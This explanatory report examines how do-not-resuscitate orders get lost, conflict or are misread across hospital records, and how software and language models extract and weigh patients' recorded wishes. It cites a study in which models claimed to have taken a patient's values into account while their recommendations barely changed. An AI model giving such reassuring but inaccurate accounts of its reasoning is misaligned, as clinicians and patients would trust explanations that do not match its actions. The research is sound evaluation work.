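| Progress notes | 48% | Not a usual first source |
| Physician's orders | 57% | Not a usual first source |
| Nursing care plan | 59% | Nurses |
| Electronic handover list | 69% | Resident doctors |
| Sheet at the front of the chart | Used only for DNR | Nurses and resident doctors |

The people who usually arrived first looked for the DNR sheet and then checked their own group's list, rather than looking at the order itself. As a result, a nurse and a doctor could reach the same bedside with different beliefs about whether the patient had a DNR order.

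Only 38 patients (20%) had complete and consistent entries. Another 38 had a conflict that could have led two clinicians to respond differently to a cardiac arrest. In most of these cases, one source listed the patient as DNR and another was blank, but in four the other source listed "full code". These serious conflicts were more common among the patients most likely to need a correct entry. The patients who had them were 83 years old on average, compared with 67 for the rest, and included seven of the ten patients receiving comfort measures.

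At the hospital with electronic orders, 12% of patients with any entry had a serious conflict, compared with 30% at the two hospitals that used paper. The hospitals may have differed in other ways. The researchers also did not ask patients what they wanted, so five matching entries could all have been wrong.

Electronic records have not solved the problem. *Partial Codes Risk Whole Confusion* (2026) examined 15 orders, for 12 patients at a children's hospital, that allowed some resuscitation measures and excluded others. Hospital policy required staff to upload a matching signed form, but about two-thirds of the patients had none. Two had a form specifying "full treatment", which contradicted the order.

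Different organisations can hold different records of the same patient's DNR status. *Charting the future* (2026) studied the charts of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. In the final six weeks of life, nursing homes listed all their patients as DNR and hospitals listed 96%. Family doctors listed 60%, and the preference was unknown for another 37%. A program that relied on the family doctor's record would often find no preference, even when the patient's nursing home had a clear entry.

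### Orders lost between settings

At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Ohio, software cancelled inpatient orders two hours after discharge, and a new admission invalidated the patient's previous resuscitation status. Staff fully resuscitated at least one patient whose earlier status was DNR.

*Code Status Reconciliation to Improve Identification and Documentation of Code Status* (Jain, Greco and Kaelber, 2017) compared code status before admission and at discharge across 80,587 MetroHealth admissions over four years. In 3.5% of encounters the patient went from "full code" to DNR, and in another 1.4% from one type of DNR order to another.

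The researchers call these differences discordance, but a change is not necessarily an error. "Full code" is the default, so many of the 3.5% may have been making their first real decision about CPR, perhaps after bad news. An error occurs if the new decision is lost at discharge and the patient returns a month later as "full code". At 3.5%, that risk applied to roughly 2,800 admissions.

Meisenberg and colleagues describe a 62-year-old woman with severe heart failure whose case resembles that of the woman with pneumonia. Her electronic record included a POLST form from ten months earlier with an order not to intubate her. A newer form, with orders against both CPR and intubation, came with her in the ambulance, but someone left it at the bedside without scanning it. The admitting doctor listed her as "full code", meaning that staff should attempt CPR and intubation if she needed them, as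 doctors had during two earlier stays that year. On the fifth day staff found her unresponsive and struggling to breathe, checked her code status in the record and intubated her. Her family produced the POLST form within hours but could not agree to remove the tube at once. About a week later she indicated that she wanted it out, and she died a few hours after staff removed it.

The team checked the order, as hospitals train people to do. The order was wrong, but its history made it look right, because clinicians had relied partly on the "full code" entries from the patient's earlier stays. The hospital also scanned paper forms only after discharge and labelled them with the scanning date instead of the signing date.

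The other case is harder to judge. A 94-year-old woman, alert and competent, came in with a broken hip and a POLST form refusing CPR and intubation, but her treatment orders were to give both. The day after surgery, staff gave her chest compressions and intubated her. She died 16 minutes after her health care proxy had the tube removed. The admitting doctor later said she had listed the options and the patient had chosen "full code". If the patient understood the choice, she had changed her mind and the order was right. But the doctor had not discussed it in depth, compared the answer with the form or written anything down, so nobody could tell whether the patient had changed her mind or misunderstood.

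### Orders that staff missed or did not follow

Even an accurate order is useless if nobody can find it in time. *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease* (2021) looked for the code status of 85 emergency patients in accompanying papers and electronic records. Two in three had no readily accessible code status. Each search could take up to 15 minutes, far longer than a doctor has once a heart has stopped.

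Outside hospital, patients often don't have their do-not-resuscitate order with them. A Japanese review, *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients’ “Do Not Attempt Resuscitation” orders* (2024), cites a study of 270 people with known orders against CPR, of whom only 15 had the documentation with them at the time of cardiac arrest.

Payne, a doctor at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, examined its records from 2011 to 2021 for patients who had an active DNR order when their hearts stopped. Of 112 such patients, 13 (11.6%) received CPR, two of them twice. Their median age was 82. Seven of the 15 attempts restarted the heart. The orders had been in place for an average of 1.66 days, so most were probably not written just minutes before the arrest.

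The 11.6% figure may be too high. The study counted patients with a diagnosis code for cardiac arrest, and staff may not use that code when a patient with a DNR order dies as expected. Including those deaths would lower the percentage. Some of the 13 may also have agreed to suspend their orders for a procedure, as the Pennsylvania surgical patients did, without anyone updating the system. Payne left the causes for later work, so it is not known how many teams missed the order and how many saw it and went ahead.

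### Hospitals that define DNR differently

A correct DNR order can still mislead someone who learned what the term means at another hospital. In *Variation in the design of Do Not Resuscitate orders*, Batten, Blythe and colleagues (2020) compared policies and order menus at seven US hospitals and interviewed physicians at each. All seven named and defined DNR orders differently. Some orders covered only cardiac arrest, while others also governed admission to intensive care or set comfort as the general aim of treatment.

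*Ethical Concerns with Variation in Hospitals' Code Status Options* (2021), which includes interviews with two of the researchers, reports that the menu of code status options at some of the hospitals studied did not match hospital policy. A program that uses the policy as its reference could therefore misinterpret orders that staff entered from the menu.

Ohio has two kinds of DNR order. "DNR Comfort Care" takes effect as soon as someone signs it, and "DNR Comfort Care – Arrest" takes effect when the heart or breathing stops. The standard Arrest order rules out intubation, but some patients, especially those with chronic lung disease, would accept a breathing tube if their breathing failed. MetroHealth therefore split the Arrest order into a version that allows intubation and one that does not. Software that stored all three MetroHealth orders as "DNR" could not distinguish a patient who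 would accept a breathing tube from one whose care should already focus on comfort.

Stanford's hospital added a "do not escalate" order, meaning that staff should not add more intensive treatment. Physicians at the hospitals in the study were unsure how to apply such labels. Stanford Medicine reports that some wondered whether a patient on comfort measures could have intravenous antibiotics, or whether another blood pressure drug counted as escalation. When the researchers gave Stanford physicians identical scenarios and code statuses, the physicians made different decisions about intubation and intensive care. The hospital then redesigned its system, and David Magnus, the study's senior author, said the disagreement fell dramatically, but he gave no figures.

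Many patients want something between full treatment and none, so hospitals have good reason to offer more than two options. But each new option needs a definition clear enough that a tired doctor at night will read it as its author intended. When a patient transfers, software should send the definition with the order, and staff at the receiving hospital should confirm which of their own options matches it.

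### From "do not resuscitate" to "do not treat"

Clinicians sometimes read a DNR order as a refusal of other care. *Resuscitation policy should focus on the patient, not the decision* (2017) warns that British doctors and nurses can confuse decisions against CPR with end-of-life care and wrongly think they should withhold other treatment. In Erie, a cardiology service refused to perform a therapeutic procedure on a patient because of a DNR order. Yet 98% of the patients interviewed there wanted antibiotics if they needed them, and 63% wanted a trial of treatment to see whether they improved.

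*Further deliberating the relationship between do-not-resuscitate and the increased risk of death* reviews research on how DNR orders relate to treatment and the risk of death. In one questionnaire, 241 physicians were less willing to give aggressive life-extending treatment to a patient with a DNR order. Another study compared 4,128 surgical patients who had DNR orders with 4,128 who did not, matched by age and procedure, and found that those with orders were more likely to die in hospital.

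The deaths are weak evidence of neglect because people who agree to DNR orders tend to be sicker, and matching by age and operation can't fully correct for that. The questionnaire is better evidence that the order itself changes doctors' decisions. Some respondents may have reasonably guessed that a patient who refused CPR would also refuse other invasive treatment, but doctors shouldn't have to guess when they can ask the patient.

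Some staff don't know what the code status options are. *The interpretation of code status concept among pediatric health care workers* (2025) surveyed 235 people who treat children in Lebanon. When asked to list the options, 40% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses answered "I do not know".

### Alerts and redesigned admissions

In February 2014 MetroHealth introduced an alert at discharge. If a patient's code status differed from the one before admission, the doctor had to choose which status would apply at home before completing the discharge. Jain and colleagues compared the two years before the change with the two years after and found that the number of patients arriving with an active DNR status rose from 2.0 to 16.7 per 1,000 admissions.

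That is a large improvement in record-keeping, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients received unwanted CPR. An alert that will not close also pressures a busy doctor to choose an option, even without asking the patient.

A New York health system redesigned its admissions more thoroughly. Zsenits, Denysenko and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cross-Checking Safety Tools, Decision Support, and Education*, describe four changes:

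- The menu offered the same options as New York's portable order form.
- Code status carried over between settings, and doctors could affirm it at admission instead of starting again.
- Software looked for unexplained differences between the new order, the old one and the decisions that doctors and nurses had recorded.
- Staff received training.

In a conference abstract, the share of patients whose DNR status continued correctly at admission rose from 12.5% to 72.7% after a hospital made four changes, and clearly preventable errors fell from 75% to none. Only 27 of the 229 patients whose charts the team reviewed had an earlier DNR status, and the percentages appear to represent 2 of 16 patients before the changes and 8 of 11 after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but each review covered only two days of admissions, there was no comparison hospital, and it is impossible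 to tell which of the four changes mattered.

A much larger evaluation found a smaller effect. Chakravartty, Silberlust and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support Leveraging Health Information Exchange improves Concordance*, connected the records at NYU Langone Health to New York's registry of portable orders. When a doctor entered a code status, the software displayed the registered order and warned of any conflict. Across 3,648 visits, the share of orders that conflicted with the registry fell by about 6 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25%. That implies a fall from roughly 24% to 18%, and some of the remaining conflicts presumably arose because patients had changed their minds.

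The NYU figure is probably a better guide to what an alert can do alone, because Meisenberg and colleagues also changed how people worked at their hospital. Admission templates now require a statement that the doctor reviewed earlier documents and discussed them with the patient or proxy, and staff scan paper forms within 24 hours. These changes address the causes the team found, but it did not report whether errors fell.

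All of these remedies make it easier to preserve an earlier decision, which helps only if the decision matched what the patient wanted. In the Erie interviews, 44% of DNR orders conflicted with patients' wishes. A hospital that continued every DNR order could therefore be continuing some that patients had never heard of. An "affirm" button should require the doctor to record who confirmed the order and when, and patients who can talk should confirm it themselves.

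### Software that learns from past orders

Software should treat the active order as an instruction to staff and as evidence, but not proof, of what the patient wants. For the woman with pneumonia, a summary that reads "patient wishes to be full code" would credit her with a wish she may never have expressed, since the origin of the order is unknown. An accurate summary would be "Full code order; no recorded discussion; scanned refusal of ventilation", which would also show the doctor what to ask her son.

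Training a model on past orders raises the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers already use code status from hospital databases. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2025), for example, sorted intensive care patients in the MIMIC-IV database into a "full code" group and a group with limits on resuscitation. That works for studying how orders change, but a "full code" group can include both patients who asked for CPR and patients whose wishes nobody checked. A model trained to predict the label would learn to treat them the same.

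In the Maryland chart audit, 14 of the 36 patients with written limits on treatment had "full code" orders. A model trained on those charts would learn from these 14 cases to assign "full code" to patients who had refused life support in writing. Testing the model against the same orders would hide this error, because it would score higher by ignoring the 14 refusals than by flagging them.

The errors lean towards the default, so more charts of the same kind would not help. In Toronto, the serious conflicts were most common among the oldest patients. A hospital that wants to train or test such a model needs some cases in which someone asked the patient, as the researchers did in Erie. It should also record how each order came about, with separate values for "full code, patient's choice" and "full code, nobody asked".

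## How language models read and weigh recorded wishes

The program that drafted an intubation order for the woman with pneumonia may never have found her scanned refusal, or it may have found and mentioned the refusal but recommended the ventilator anyway. A hospital has to test for each failure separately, because a better search can help only with the first.

Most of the recent research is on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a document without special training for the task. Older software searched for keywords or learned from thousands of hand-labelled notes.

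### Finding a wish in the notes

Doctors often record a conversation about a patient's wishes in a free-text "goals-of-care" note. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* (Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues at UC San Diego, 2026) tested whether a model could turn such notes into a short table. Nurses read 100 notes, each about a different patient, and recorded the patient's priorities, the code status, the person who would decide if the patient could not, and any completed forms. Mistral 24.07 then extracted the same information, with instructions to write "Not stated" when it was missing from the note. The team also tried Llama 3.1 but dropped it after a pilot because its answers were less consistent.

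The researchers compared the answers using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists match, where 1 is the closest possible match. Mistral scored 0.81 for code status, 0.78 for forms, 0.77 for priorities and 0.61 for the decision-maker.

These scores measure similarity, so 0.81 does not mean that 81% of the code statuses were right. "Patient wants CPR" and "patient does not want CPR" can score as fairly similar because they share most of their words. The scores don't show how many of the 100 code statuses were wrong or in which direction, which a hospital would want to know. More usefully, a hospital doctor rated the answers for 20 notes on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The model averaged 3 and the nurses 4.

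The researchers attribute the weak result for identifying decision-makers to notes that mention the person only indirectly or in varied terms. A note might record a long talk with a daughter and add in passing that her brother holds the power of attorney. A model that picked the daughter would send the doctor to the wrong relative.

Because the study used one note per patient, it also could not test whether the model can tell a current wish from an old one. Ekbote and colleagues call that ability critical for use in high-stakes care. The doctors treating the woman with pneumonia already have a refusal, and their main problem is knowing whether it still applies.

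Models are better at the simpler task of detecting whether a conversation took place. *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.3, which had no training for the task, with a program trained on 4,642 hand-labelled notes. In a test on 617 patients, the two did equally well. Given one patient with a documented discussion and one without, each would rank the first higher about 98% of the time. Such discussions made up less than 1% of the text, so either one could save a doctor a lot of reading, though somebody would still have to work out what the patient decided.

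The wording of the instructions can also change a model's answer. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it read hospital discharge summaries and fill in 17 fields, including one for DNR and do-not-intubate status, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin requested the same information in three differently worded prompts. With the smaller model, 69% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". The smaller model therefore rarely contradicted itself outright, but it did not reliably distinguish a record that rules something out from one that doesn't mention it.

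Treating "no" and "not documented" as the same answer removed most of the disagreement. For the larger model, typical agreement rose to 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The do-not-resuscitate (DNR) field was still among the four least consistent, and its remaining disagreement was about whether the summary recorded such an order at all. The field's name, "dnr_dni_documented", may be one reason. A summary that lists a patient as "full code" documents a code status but no DNR order, so a model could defensibly answer either way.

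Murin measured consistency without correct answers to compare against, so three matching answers could all be wrong. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. A hospital that has tested an extraction program should therefore test it again when it accepts a new model from the vendor.

Summaries can also fail by leaving things out. TechTarget reports that researchers who studied an AI tool for drafting discharge summaries considered its high rate of omissions the biggest remaining hurdle. A doctor reviewing a draft can correct a false sentence fairly easily, but she can't notice a missing refusal unless she already knows about it or checks the chart.

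### What a flag should trigger

In this example with invented numbers, a hospital runs an extraction program on the records of 10,000 inpatients, 8% of whom have a recorded DNR wish. The program flags 95% of the patients who have such a wish (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | DNR wish in the record | No DNR wish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 760 | 184 | 944 |
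| Not flagged | 40 | 9,016 | 9,056 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

About one in five of the 944 flags are wrong (184). The program classifies about 98% of all patients correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would still be right for about 92%.

The share of correct flags depends on how common the wish is:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

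With the numbers above, the share of flags that are correct is 0.076 ÷ (0.076 + 0.0184), or about 81%. On a palliative care ward where 40% of patients had a DNR wish, 3% of the program's flags would be wrong. If 1% of patients in hospital for planned surgery had a DNR wish, about two-thirds of the flags for that group would be wrong.

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* reports very similar figures from a real test of a different task, in which a language model looked for patients who had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. The model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%. Of the patients, 7.5% had lived in such a facility, and 78% of the model's flags were correct. On notes from Johns Hopkins, where fewer patients had lived in one and specificity fell to 93%, only 40% of flags were correct. Revising the prompt raised that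 to 52%. A vendor's accuracy figures from one hospital are therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong at another.

A flag that is wrong one time in five is still a good reason for a nurse to open the chart. She can check that the document belongs to this patient, read what it covers and, if the patient can talk, ask about it. Checking 944 flags among 10,000 patients would take about 79 hours at five minutes each. That time seems worth spending to find 760 recorded wishes that staff might otherwise have overlooked.

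The same flag should never create a DNR order. If it did, staff would be under orders not to attempt CPR on 184 people whose records contain no such wish. Some of the other 760 would also get the wrong order, because a program can correctly extract a wish from a record that is out of date or was wrong from the start.

An unflagged patient may still have refused CPR, as the 40 missed patients had. These 40 are fewer than one in 200 of the unflagged patients, so a doctor could easily come to treat "no flag" as "no refusal". The screen should read "no DNR wish found", and staff should keep asking patients about CPR at admission.

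In the nursing-home study, the model also failed to process 3 of 1,020 notes because its safety filter blocked them for containing material about violence or self-harm. The same filter might well block a note in which a patient explains that she would rather die than live on a machine. If it does, the program should report the note as unread.

A UCSF proposal describes a model that would collect goals-of-care conversations in one part of the record, running in the background "without the need for additional clinician or staff support". This is reasonable if the doctor then reads the conversations, but much riskier if the program converts them into a one-word status that people act on without opening the note. Ekbote and colleagues suggest a summary table with links to each source, which would take little extra effort to build and would let a doctor check the wording in seconds.

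### Whether a preference changes the recommendation

A program that has the patient's wishes still has to use them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two short cases based on real encounter notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no family doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements from the patient, for a total of 104 trials. In one statement, the patient says that "quality of life matters more than length of life". In another, the patient will accept higher risks for a chance of a better outcome.

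Each model had to make a recommendation, rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and report whether it had taken the patient's values into account. In every readable answer to a patient with a stated preference, the models reported that they had, but their ratings changed much less than that suggests.

| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Share of the largest possible shift | Shifts in the expected direction |
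|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |

In places, the paper mistakenly gives the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum. The largest possible shift on a scale from 1 to 5 is four points, so shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of the maximum.

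Even the corrected percentages probably make the models look less responsive than they were. A model that starts at 2 can drop by only one point, however strongly the patient wants less treatment. Four of the 12 statements, such as a request to hear all the options, were not expected to affect aggressiveness. Nobody knows how much a good doctor would have changed the recommendation, either. If the best treatment is already the safest one, a patient who asks for the safest option should get the same recommendation as before.

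The experiment also used only two cases, with one run of each combination, and the models graded their own recommendations without a clinician checking the grades. Newer models have since replaced all four. The differences between models are therefore only suggestive, including the finding that GPT-5.2 started out more aggressive than Claude or Gemini.

The gap between the models' explanations and their recommendations is more worrying, because a doctor will see the explanations. A sentence such as "in view of her preference for comfort" reassures the reader whether or not the preference changed the recommendation. Basu tried to close the gap by telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before recommending, but the average shift in its recommendations fell slightly. Making it score each option against several criteria raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five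 out of eight, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital can test for the problem by running a case with and without the patient's statement and comparing only the recommendations.

### Tests on ethics cases

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, compared three models with a panel of five physicians on 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, each with a yes-or-no question. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from an ambulance crew. He is distressed but knows who and where he is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

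The models at first matched the physicians' majority answer in 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, little better than chance. After Mugu refined the prompts, they matched it in 38 to 40. But the refining and the final test used the same 44 cases, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. A prompt's wording can also hint at the answer. When asked whether a surgeon could go ahead with non-urgent surgery on a nine-year-old brought in by her teacher, Gemini answered yes. It answered no when the question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", but a doctor who knew to ask that would have little need for the model's answer.

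Seven of the 44 cases were about refusing treatment, but Mugu does not report their results separately. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also old.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested 12 newer models on 50 dilemmas and asked 25 US physicians to decide the same cases. Each case offers two medically reasonable choices that favour different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or letting him go home. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much priority each model or physician gave to autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and fairness.

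Most of the models fell within the physicians' range, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro did not. Those four gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages are rough. When other physicians relabelled which values each choice served, only half the models kept the same top priority, although the ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed fairly little.

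The models also repeated their own answers far more consistently than the physicians agreed with each other. In almost half the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians made the same choice, yet a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Its written explanation usually covered the values on both sides before giving that answer. A patient whose doctor gives autonomy little weight can ask for another doctor, but if a whole hospital uses one model, the second opinion may come from that model too.

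Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences that expressed the values in each case. For the three models they tested this way, rewording those sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing their meaning changed 23%. The models therefore responded to the content, but about three-quarters of their decisions stayed the same after the reversal. Some of those decisions may rightly have stayed the same, since other facts in a case can settle it.

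The patient's age or ethnicity can also affect an answer when it should not. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 loaded questions in July 2024, such as why all Black patients want to go to hospital when they die. Three palliative care doctors judged the answers and identified bias in 33% of their ratings, most often because the answer accepted the false premise. The researchers also tested 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. The doctors identified bias in 26% of these ratings, usually out of concern that the model might withhold care from one of the two patients. These rates are uncertain because the doctors often disagreed. At least one doctor saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%.

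Developers rarely check whether their software works equally well for different groups. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies and found that 105 did not address the question. Only 21 of the 121 involved software that had been put to use in real care.

Tests of how models handle outright refusals, such as a signed card refusing blood, are much harder to find. None of the statements in Basu's experiment is a refusal. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) include refusal in a wider score. The Japanese benchmark *JMedEthicBench* (2026) lists violations of the right to refuse treatment among the faults that graders look for. One of several criteria in *MedConstBench* (2026) gives zero to two points for respecting a patient's values and objections. With this kind of scoring, an answer that overrode a refusal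 could lose two points but make up for them by describing the risks well.

A useful test would present the same emergency several times, changing only the patient's statement. She might say nothing, express a mild dislike of the treatment, refuse it, or refuse it and then withdraw the refusal. The test would mainly measure how often the model recommended the refused treatment, and would separately count how often it withheld treatment she had not refused. The newest OpenAI model in the experiments above is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so today's models may well do better, but a high score on general medical questions would not show whether they do.

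### Why a refusal should limit the options

A formula that Chandak and colleagues used to estimate priorities is a convenient way to see what goes wrong when a program weighs a refusal. They fitted it to decisions that models and physicians had already made, and did not propose it as a way to make them. For two options, it gives the probability *p* of choosing the first:

log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

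Each *w* is the weight on one of the four values. Each Δ ranges from −2 to 2 and measures how much better or worse the first option does on that value than the second.

Suppose a bleeding patient has refused blood, and the first option is to transfuse her anyway. In this example, which uses invented numbers, autonomy has a weight of 1.0, doing good 0.8 and avoiding harm 0.6. Transfusion scores −2 on autonomy, +2 on doing good, +1 on avoiding harm and 0 on fairness. The total is −2.0 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of choosing the transfusion, even though the patient refused it and autonomy has the largest weight.

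This scheme classes each option as respecting autonomy, violating it or neutral, so a transfusion could score the same −2 whether the patient has forbidden it or would merely rather avoid it. If a designer raised the weight on autonomy until refusals always prevailed, mild preferences scored this way would always prevail too.

The better design removes a refused treatment from the list before weighing the options, so the refusal itself is not weighed. If a patient has refused blood, the program should compare only the treatments that remain. *Ethics in the operating room*, a review of the literature on surgery, mentions other fluids, different preparation before the operation and extra precautions during it. The program can then use the patient's other preferences to help choose among these.

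This matches the law in England, where a valid and applicable advance refusal binds doctors however much good the treatment would do. In Poland, according to *Cultural competences among future nurses and midwives*, a card refusing blood binds the attending doctor if the patient has signed it and two witnesses have confirmed it.

A request for treatment is less binding than a refusal. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a patient who has run out of standard therapies and clearly wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. The AI in the example puts reducing risk ahead of that wish. It may have struck the wrong balance, but it was right to weigh the two, because a patient's request does not oblige a doctor to give treatment that is likely to do more harm than good. If the same patient had refused the treatment, the AI should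 have accepted the refusal without weighing it against the risks.

The answer to one question in *MedEthicEval* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, shows how easily the two can be confused. A man of 68 urgently needs a new heart valve but may not fully understand the operation. The answer weighs his autonomy against his welfare, suggests that his doctor and family decide together, and adds that operating quickly may be best if his condition is critical. This advice is sensible for a man who has refused nothing. But if he had signed a refusal of valve surgery while he had capacity, doctors who followed the same reasoning would ignore it.

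The limit also needs to be enforced by something more reliable than the model's instructions. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic program for clinics with few resources that must never recommend drug doses. Its developers did not trust the language model to obey a written instruction, so ordinary code screens each question before the model receives it. In a test of 21 questions, the screen blocked the nine it should have and passed the other 12. The developers argue that such code gives the same result every time and keeps working when someone replaces the model.

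A hospital could use the same approach for a patient's refusal. Once a clinician has confirmed that the refusal applies, ordinary code could remove the refused treatment from any set of orders the model drafts. A language model could still help find the refusal, but the code would remove the treatment even if the model later failed to take the refusal into account. Twenty-one questions is a very small test, though, and requests for drug doses are much easier to recognise than the many ways people refuse treatment.

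### Deciding whether the refusal applies

A refusal only works as a limit after someone has judged that it is valid and covers the case. Several papers in *Ethics in the operating room* point out that patients do not always state their wishes unambiguously, so the surgeon has to assess how clearly anyone knows them. The woman with pneumonia refused "mechanical ventilation" years ago, and code cannot determine whether she had a few days of treatable illness in mind.

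Whether she meant her refusal to cover treatable pneumonia depends on what she wrote, what she told her family and what she has said since. Even if a ventilator would help her greatly, that is no evidence that she meant to allow it, because she may have known it could save her when she refused it.

The two questions are hard to separate in practice. A doctor who badly wants to treat will notice every ambiguity in a refusal, as Dr Shulman did with Mrs Malette's card, and a model trained on doctors' decisions could pick up the same habit. It might never recommend overriding a refusal, but conclude whenever the treatment looked promising that the refusal did not apply, and give an explanation that read like careful interpretation.

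Hospitals can check for this by giving the model the same refusal with two different prognoses, one good and one poor, and asking only whether the refusal covers the treatment. If the wording doesn't mention prognosis and nothing else suggests that it mattered to the patient, the answer should be the same both times. A model that finds more doubt when the odds of survival are better is weighing the refusal against the chance of survival, when it was asked only to interpret it.

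High stakes justify a more careful inquiry, such as a call to the patient's son or a second doctor's reading of the form. A program can help by setting out the evidence on each side. A clinician should then decide whether the refusal applies and record the reason. If the patient told her son in March that she would accept a short time on a ventilator, that is a reason to think the refusal doesn't apply. A good chance of recovery is not a reason to set it aside unless she made her refusal depend on her chances.

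## Surrogates and algorithms that predict preferences

If the woman's refusal does not cover treatable pneumonia, or if she has withdrawn it, someone else has to decide about the ventilator. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospital patients lacked capacity when a key decision was due. Many of them had no directive, or had one too vague to help. Relatives then have to estimate what the patient would have wanted, and they are often wrong. Some ethicists have therefore proposed software to make this estimate or help with it.

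### Who decides, and by what standard

An agent the patient appointed normally has first authority to decide. In Georgia the agent outranks everyone else, including a court-appointed guardian, on matters the directive covers, unless the directive says otherwise. If there is no agent or guardian, many US states use a list of relatives, commonly starting with the spouse and then the adult children. English law gives relatives no such power. Clinicians decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family, unless the patient or a court has authorised someone to decide. The woman's son could therefore be her decision-maker in some US states, while in England clinicians might only consult him.

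Some patients lack capacity and have no recognised surrogate. The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) calls these patients "unrepresented".

Under substituted judgment, the surrogate makes the choice the patient would have made. A son who would want every possible treatment for himself should still refuse the ventilator if his mother would have refused it. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most. Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order, in which a surrogate should first follow what the patient said about the treatment or, failing that, what her values and past choices suggest she would prefer. Best interests apply only when nobody knows enough about her to infer her preference.

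### What a surrogate may not do

A surrogate cannot overrule a patient who can decide for herself. In Georgia, the patient's decision prevails if her doctor finds that she understands the general nature of the treatment. Georgia also bars agents from consenting to psychosurgery, sterilisation or involuntary hospitalisation, and the directive can set further limits.

Laws differ on whether an agent can depart from the patient's written instructions. Georgia's statute gives the agent's directions about life support priority over those instructions unless the directive specifies otherwise. If the woman lived in Georgia and had appointed her son, he might be able to accept a ventilator that she had refused in writing. A patient in Georgia who wants her refusal to bind her agent has to say so in the directive. If a program left that sentence out of a summary, the agent's decision would appear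 to take priority over her refusal.

### The Alicea case

In 2009, Bucilla Stephenson, then 89, signed a directive naming her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, as her agent. She had told Alicea that she did not want to rely on a machine to live. Alicea had already had to take her father off a ventilator, and Stephenson did not want her to face that decision again.

In March 2012 Stephenson entered a hospital in Augusta, Georgia, with pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure. Alicea gave staff the directive and four telephone numbers. They put the directive in the chart, but not at the front, where hospital policy required it. Alicea told the surgeon, Phillip Catalano, not to use CPR or "heroic measures". When an intensive care doctor asked her about ventilation, she told him to call her before intubating her grandmother, and he wrote this in the notes twice.

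Around 4 a.m. on 7 March, nurses feared that Stephenson's breathing was about to fail and phoned Catalano at home. One of them asked whether he wanted to call Alicea. He replied, "I'm not going to call her at six o'clock in the morning", and told the doctor on duty to intubate. That doctor reached the bedside at 4.50. Nobody called Alicea before or after the intubation, and her husband found Stephenson on the ventilator when he visited at about eight.

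Catalano later explained that staff could always take the tube out but could not undo a death. That is a good reason for an ambulance crew to treat a stranger, but a much weaker one when the hospital has the agent's number and most of an hour to ring it. Alicea also had to decide whether to have the tube removed. A doctor told her that removing it would cause her grandmother to suffocate and die, so she agreed to more surgery, a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (an opening in the neck for breathing). A week later Stephenson's kidneys were shutting down. Alicea authorised staff to withdraw the ventilator, the decision her grandmother had tried to spare her, and Stephenson died three days later.

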